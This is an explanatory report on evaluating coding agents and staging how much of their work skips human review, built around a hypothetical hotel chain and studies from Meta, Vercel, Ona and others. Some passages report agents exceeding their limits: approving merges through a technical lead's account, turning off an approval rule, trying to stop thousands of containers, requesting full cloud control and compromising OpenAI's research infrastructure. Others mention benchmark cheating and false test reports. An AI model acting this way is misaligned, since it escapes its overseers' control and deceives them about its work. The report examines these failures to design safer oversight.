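Agents' code can also match the quality of established human work. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten Linux utilities, which are small, widely used programs such as `grep`, which searches text. The agents worked from the manuals and could not run the existing programs or read their code.

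Shafique and colleagues then tested the old and new versions with fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or slightly altered input and checks for crashes and hangs. They used simple random input and AFL++, a tool that tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and uses this to choose later inputs. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human-written ones and often more so. They had fewer memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for text, but were more likely to hang, for example in an endless loop.

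A program can survive fuzzing and still give wrong answers. For example, a version of `grep` that printed nothing for any input would never crash. Shafique and colleagues tested the programs against their manuals but did not require the output to match the originals exactly. The human-written versions may also have features that users rely on but the manuals leave out. The model had probably seen some of the original code in training, although the team found no noticeable similarity between the original and new programs.

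A person supervised the agents. One stage turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and another planned the design. When the manual left something out or was ambiguous, the agent proposed an answer and a person decided. Agents then wrote the code one feature at a time and ran the tests after each, including existing public tests where available. Shafique and colleagues stress that the quality depended heavily on the instructions and on how the person in charge responded.

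The result shows how well agents can do with a detailed specification, good tests and a person who settles unclear points. It doesn't show that they can change an existing system as safely. Shafique and colleagues mention another study in which agents added features to existing code. The best agent produced a correct and secure patch only 23.8% of the time.

### What causes the gap

Real work often depends on facts that aren't in the repository. A hotel chain's programmers may know that one tour operator's guests always pay after they leave, so their unpaid bookings aren't errors. An agent could follow the code correctly and still be wrong to cancel those bookings. A benchmark task has to include enough information for a fair test, which removes one of the main difficulties of real work.

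Requests can also be vague because the person making them hasn't decided what they want. "Make the booking page less confusing" could mean fewer questions, clearer prices or a different layout. Even the manuals for Linux utilities, which have described the same programs for many years, left questions that somebody had to answer.

People usually settle such questions by talking to each other, but most coding benchmarks give the agent nobody to ask. Measures of unassisted success can penalise asking. Suppose one agent checks with the hotel's accountant before changing a tax rule, and another guesses correctly. Only the second agent's success counts as unassisted, although the first agent would be safer to use.

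Slow feedback affects both how agents learn and how they work. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers at once. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' research judgement, though they also said Codex had helped produce key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The hotel chain's agent can check a date calculation within seconds, but the chain may need a whole summer to learn whether a new pricing rule was a good idea.

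The choice of tasks adds to these differences. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to score well on them. Benchmark builders also look for tasks that separate the newest models from older ones, and such tasks may be a poor guide to whether a model can do a person's job.

A team can learn which causes matter most in its own work by giving failed tasks back to the agent with more help. Suppose the hotel chain's agent has failed 40 tasks. When the chain adds a page of background to each, the agent completes 14. When it also states exactly what the result should be, the agent completes another ten. The chain should also rerun the original 40 tasks unchanged, because some will succeed by luck. If the agent completes five that way, the background accounts for only about nine of the 14.

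## Deciding how much work to delegate without supervision

Suppose the hotel chain has tested its agent and must now decide which of its changes can go live before a person has read them. It could work through seven steps:

1. Define one class of task.
2. State what a failure would cost and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Use public benchmarks to shortlist agents.
4. Run those agents on a sample of the chain's past and current work.
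5. Record every intervention and every escaped defect.
6. Widen the agent's permission in stages.
7. Measure again after any change of model or harness.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent pull requests merged into established public repositories in May and June 2026 and found that 44% had no human reviewer on GitHub, though some of the people who started those agents may have read the code themselves.

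### Defining the class and the cost of failure

A class of changes should be narrow enough that its failures have similar causes and consequences. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes sorting changes into ten kinds of work and five levels of impact, which makes fifty groups. The impact level depends on how far a change reaches and how easily someone could undo it. A one-line change to billing code can be riskier than a long documentation update.

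Software should be able to check whether a change belongs to the class of work delegated without supervision. The agent company Ona lets an AI reviewer approve changes of fewer than 1,000 lines that don't touch databases, infrastructure, login rules or audit logs. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, explains that engineers can't classify their own changes because they would be tempted to call them low-risk.

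Automatic sorting makes mistakes too. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that its language model labels 92% of security changes as high-risk. The other 8% could skip review, so Vercel adds fixed rules that require a person to review any change that touches certain protected files or at least 100 files.

The chain then estimates how much harm a failure in the class would do. It can refund a double charge, though it may lose the customer, but it can't undo a leak of passport details. If a class could produce a failure that can't be undone, good test results are not enough to justify unsupervised work, and the chain first needs a control that makes the failure impossible.

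### Testing agents on the chain's own work

Public benchmarks are mainly useful for ruling agents out. The chain chooses benchmarks that resemble its class of task, treats agents as tied if their scores differ by less than the margin of error, and drops any agent that often cheats. It then tests the two or three that remain in the harness it plans to use.

For past work, the chain picks finished changes at random, restores the code to its earlier state and gives the agent the original request. For current work, a programmer does the job as usual while the agent prepares its own change, which nobody installs. Ona spent two weeks tracking which changes its human reviewers approved without adding anything. Vercel spent about three weeks labelling changes silently and correcting the labels before its engineers saw any.

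The log for each change should include the model and harness versions, every intervention and its reason, the time spent on review, and any defect found later. It should also show who made the decision, which the account name alone may not reveal. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined 263 merges at a financial-technology start-up whose rules required approval from someone other than the author. In 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded it as the lead's own. A few days earlier, agents had also turned off the approval rule while individual merges went through. An agent should therefore have its own account, without permission to change the rules it works under.

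### What each indicator can settle

The limits in the last column are examples for the hotel chain. A team should set its own before it sees any results.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that should stop delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented packages and functions | Whether the names in the code are real | Whether they are the right ones for the job | An unapproved package gets past the checks |
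| Needed files opened | Whether the agent finds the code a change affects | Whether it understands that code | It misses a needed file in over 5% of changes |
| Repair of its own faults without hints | Whether it recovers unaided | How often it makes faults | It breaks as many good patches as it repairs bad ones |
| Success on every repeat | Whether results depend on luck | Whether the tests are right | Results vary on tasks whose failures the tests can't detect |
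| Success by task length | How large a job to delegate | Success on other kinds of work | The rate at the length in use falls below the agreed minimum |
| Accuracy of its reports | Whether people can rely on its account | The quality of the code | It reports a test that never ran |
| Acceptance by maintainers | Whether the code is fit to keep | Faults that reviewers miss | Maintainers find a blocking fault in over 5% of a sample |
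| Interventions | How much help it needs | Whether it should have asked for more | The rate rises for two months |
| Escaped defects | What every check missed | Defects nobody has found yet | More than 4 per 100 changes, or any harm that nobody can undo |
| Forbidden actions attempted | Whether it respects its limits | What it would do in a new situation | Any attempt that only luck prevented |

Averaging these indicators would hide a disqualifying weakness. If an agent scored 95 out of 100 on nine indicators and 10 on the tenth, the accuracy of its reports, its average would be 86.5. It would rank above an agent that scored 86 on everything, even though nobody could trust it when it reported that the tests had passed.

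*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves AI-written changes without human review if they pass three layers of checks: fixed rules, a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, and a language model that reads the code. A single sign of risk in the code sends the change to a person.

A weak result can be acceptable if a separate check catches the failures that the weakness causes. If the agent invents packages but the harness installs only packages on an approved list, the inventions waste time and do little other harm. If the agent misunderstands requests, tests it wrote are no protection, because they will contain the same misunderstanding. A summary on daily.dev compares this to AI marking its own homework. Finding out whether a check offsets a weakness requires counting how many of those particular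 failures it catches.

### What human review is worth

Suppose the chain delegates 200 changes from one class. It later finds that 174 (87%) were correct, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 91%. Automated tests caught 12 of the 26 faulty changes. Human reviewers caught eight of the remaining 14, and six escaped. Reviewing a change costs $60, and an escaped defect costs $4,000 on average.

| | With review | Without review |
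|---|---|---|
| Escaped defects per 100 changes | 3 | 7 |
| Cost of escaped defects, per change | $120 | $280 |
| Cost of review, per change | $60 | $0 |
| Total per change | $180 | $280 |

Review costs $60 a change and prevents four defects per 100 changes. At $4,000 per escaped defect, it saves an average of $160 a change, which is $100 more than it costs, so the chain should keep it. If an escaped defect cost less than $1,500, review would cost more than it saves, because 4% of $1,500 is $60.

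With only eight catches, the 95% interval for the share of changes in which review catches a defect runs from about 2% to 8%. At 2%, review is still worth $80 a change, so the conclusion holds, but the break-even cost of a defect rises to $3,000. If the true cost of a defect were also only $2,500, less than the chain's estimate, review would be worth $50 a change and would cost more than it saves.

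The calculation leaves out the cost of waiting. At Vercel, pull requests used to take an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. If a delay like that cost the chain more than $100 a change, it would cancel the benefit of reviewing. But review may be worth more than calculated, because six is only the number of escaped defects found so far, and others may take months to appear. Reviewers also learn the code as they read it.

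The result can change if the chain defines the class more narrowly. Suppose 120 of the 200 changes affected only text and layout, where a defect costs $200, and review caught one fault among them. Review was then worth less than $2 per change for those 120 and about $400 per change for the other 80. The chain could stop reviewing text and layout and spend the time on the rest. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents check every change, with people approving only those that are high-risk, architecturally new or subject to regulation. In this example, limiting human approval in this way would be right only for work where review catches too little to cover its cost.

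### Escaped defects and change-failure rates

Many organisations already track a change-failure rate, which DX's *Change failure rate* defines as the percentage of releases that harm the service or need a fix. It differs from the rate of escaped defects partly because it depends on how many changes go into each release. If 3% of changes contain an escaped defect and each release contains ten changes, about 26% of releases will contain at least one. Releasing each change separately would lower the rate to 3% without improving the code. The change-failure rate also omits defects that nobody notices, such as a slightly wrong invoice.

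Surveys of whole organisations link AI to more failures. Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* summarises research by DORA, a long-running programme on software delivery, which found that teams using more AI delivered faster but had more failed changes and more rework. The *AI Engineering Report 2026* by Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, describes more code, declining quality and accelerating incidents. Nielsen's *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) quotes the report's finding that the chance of an incident per merged change had more than tripled.

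The size of the effect is very uncertain. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) cites a 2026 DORA report as finding that incidents per pull request rose 242%, monthly incidents rose nearly 60%, and the modelled change-failure rate rose from 5% to 6%. If the first two figures described the same teams, those teams would have merged fewer than half as many pull requests as before, yet the DORA report links AI to more coding work. The figures probably come from different groups or different kinds of average.

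Merging more changes produces more defects even if the defect rate stays the same. In the four weeks after Ona began automatic approval, its engineers merged 4,149 of their own pull requests, up from 1,316. If 3% of changes had contained an escaped defect in both periods, the number of defective changes would have risen from about 39 to 124. Stark reports how much faster the work became but gives no defect rate.

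### Widening permission in stages

The hotel chain could use four stages.

| Stage | What happens to the agent's change | What the chain needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Nobody installs it | Results within every limit in the table of indicators |
| Review first | A person approves it before release | At least 200 changes, with review catching too few defects to cover its cost |
| Review later | It goes to two hotels, and a person reads it within a day | Few defects found in those late reviews |
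| Sampling | It goes to all hotels gradually, and a person reads one change in five | – |

In the worked example, review is still worthwhile, so the agent stays at the "review first" stage. After any result that should stop delegation, the agent moves back at least one stage.

In a canary release, a small group of users gets a change first. A hotel chain might release the change to two hotels and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This limits the damage from obvious faults but can miss uncommon ones. If a defect affects one booking in 1,000 and the two hotels take 200 bookings during the trial, the trial has only an 18% chance of revealing it.

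Meta has applied staged permission on the largest scale. By May 2026, its system had reviewed over 535,000 changes and installed about 332,000. The system keeps a separate record for each set of AI agent instructions. Changes made under those instructions can skip human review only after the record shows 60 days without an incident, few reversals and few human rejections. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes. By default, only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk qualify, but this rises to 50% for instructions with a good record. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still stop them.

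Reviewed changes had one-third the reversal rate of Meta's other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate. Much of that difference probably comes from choosing safe changes for review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would then have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged ones, even without review. Meta also relaxed its risk limit from the 25% of changes with the lowest risk to the lowest 50%, but the paper gives a single incident rate for the whole period, so it doesn't show how the newly admitted changes performed.

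Vercel decided in advance to end its trial of letting low-risk changes skip review if reversals exceeded 5.1%, three times the normal rate, if rollbacks tripled, or if engineers turned against it. None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review had to be reversed, compared with two of the 513 that people reviewed. Engineers could still ask for a review, so the reviewed group may have contained the changes that worried them. The 5.1% limit was also loose, because reviewed low-risk changes had a reversal rate of 0.4%, which could have risen 13-fold before reaching it. A stopping rule should be based on the normal reversal rate for the same class of change.

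A record without failures sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after 500 approvals at the marketing-software company Customer.io, which is consistent with a true incident rate of up to 0.6%. If each incident cost $4,000, that rate would mean an average loss of $24 per change. A $60 review of each change would then cost more than it saved, provided smaller defects were also rare.

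Comparisons between human and AI code need similar care. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service company Intercom, reports reversal rates of 0.53% for AI-written server code and 5.39% for code written by people. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write by hand may be unusually difficult.

Once changes skip review, they stop adding to the approval record that justified skipping it. PagerDuty plans to have people review a sample of automatically merged changes, though in July it was still collecting evidence and had not let its system merge anything. The sample has to be large enough to catch faults, because if 7% of changes are faulty, 20 sampled changes will contain no faults about 23% of the time. PagerDuty also suggests occasionally returning a group of changes to full review to check whether the results still hold.

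### Reviewers who grow less careful

The value of review in the worked example depends on reviewers continuing to catch 8 of every 14 faults that reach them. As the agent improves, reviewers will see fewer faults and may check less carefully.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The last comparison involves few people, but it suggests that seeing the agent fail makes people more careful only briefly.

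Anthropic tested a simpler kind of approval by showing 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests, and 13.6% blocked it. The share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

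Evidence from real projects is more ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests between January and July 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate may have risen because the agents improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed the same reviews and found that the comments reviewers still wrote were as specific and useful as before.

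For the hotel chain, review is worth its cost only if reviewers catch at least three of the 14 faults that reach them in every 200 changes, or about 21%. They currently catch 57%. If that rate fell in the same proportion as in Anthropic's test, it would be about 17%, and review would cost more than it saved. Dropping review would be a poor response, because more than 11 faults per 200 changes would already be getting past reviewers. The chain could instead give each reviewer fewer changes or rotate the work.

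The chain can detect the decline by planting known faults in the changes it sends to reviewers, then removing those faults before release. If reviewers catch 23 of 40 planted faults one quarter and 12 of 40 the next, they are probably growing less careful. The approval rate alone can't show this, because it also rises when the agent gets better.

### Rare failures that no average captures

Suppose one change in 5,000 destroys the bookings database, at a cost of $2 million. That adds $400 to the expected cost of every change, more than all the other costs in the worked example combined. Yet 200 changes would have a 96% chance of including no such failure, and the chain's average of $4,000 per defect would not reflect the risk. Even 10,000 changes without such a failure would not rule out a rate of about one in 3,300.

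Ordinary checks don't remove the risk. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company where a small fraction of changes cause severe incidents, even though the company tests and reviews every change and releases it to a few users first. The one change that caused an incident during Vercel's trial had a high-risk label, and a person had approved it.

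Severe failures can also come from what an agent does while it works. Anthropic describes one agent that tried to stop programs on about 2,000 groups of containers, and another that requested full control of a cloud account when it needed only read access to billing. Anthropic's automated check blocked both. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Success rates on delegated tasks would not have predicted this behavior.

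The chain can't measure such rare failures in time, so it has to limit what the agent can do. The agent's account should have no permission to delete bookings or read passport details. It should also have no access to the backups, and somebody should practise restoring them. If the database were deleted, working hourly backups could limit the loss to an hour of bookings. The log should also list blocked attempts by severity, since an agent that often tries to exceed its permissions is a risk even if every attempt fails.

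### Measuring again after a change

These results apply only to the combination of model, harness, instructions and permissions that was tested. At Ona, changing the model counts as a material change to the approval policy, and the head of product design and engineering must approve it. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the chain should use a fixed version where it can and repeat a small test every month where it can't.

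The 200 changes from the worked example can serve as that test, if the chain keeps the original requests and the code as it stood. If a new model gets 80% of them right instead of 87%, chance could just about explain the difference, so the chain should look at the tasks where the two models disagree. It should also add recent work, because the old tasks will resemble its current jobs less over time. The new combination should start again at "review first" until it has its own record, even if its benchmark scores are higher.
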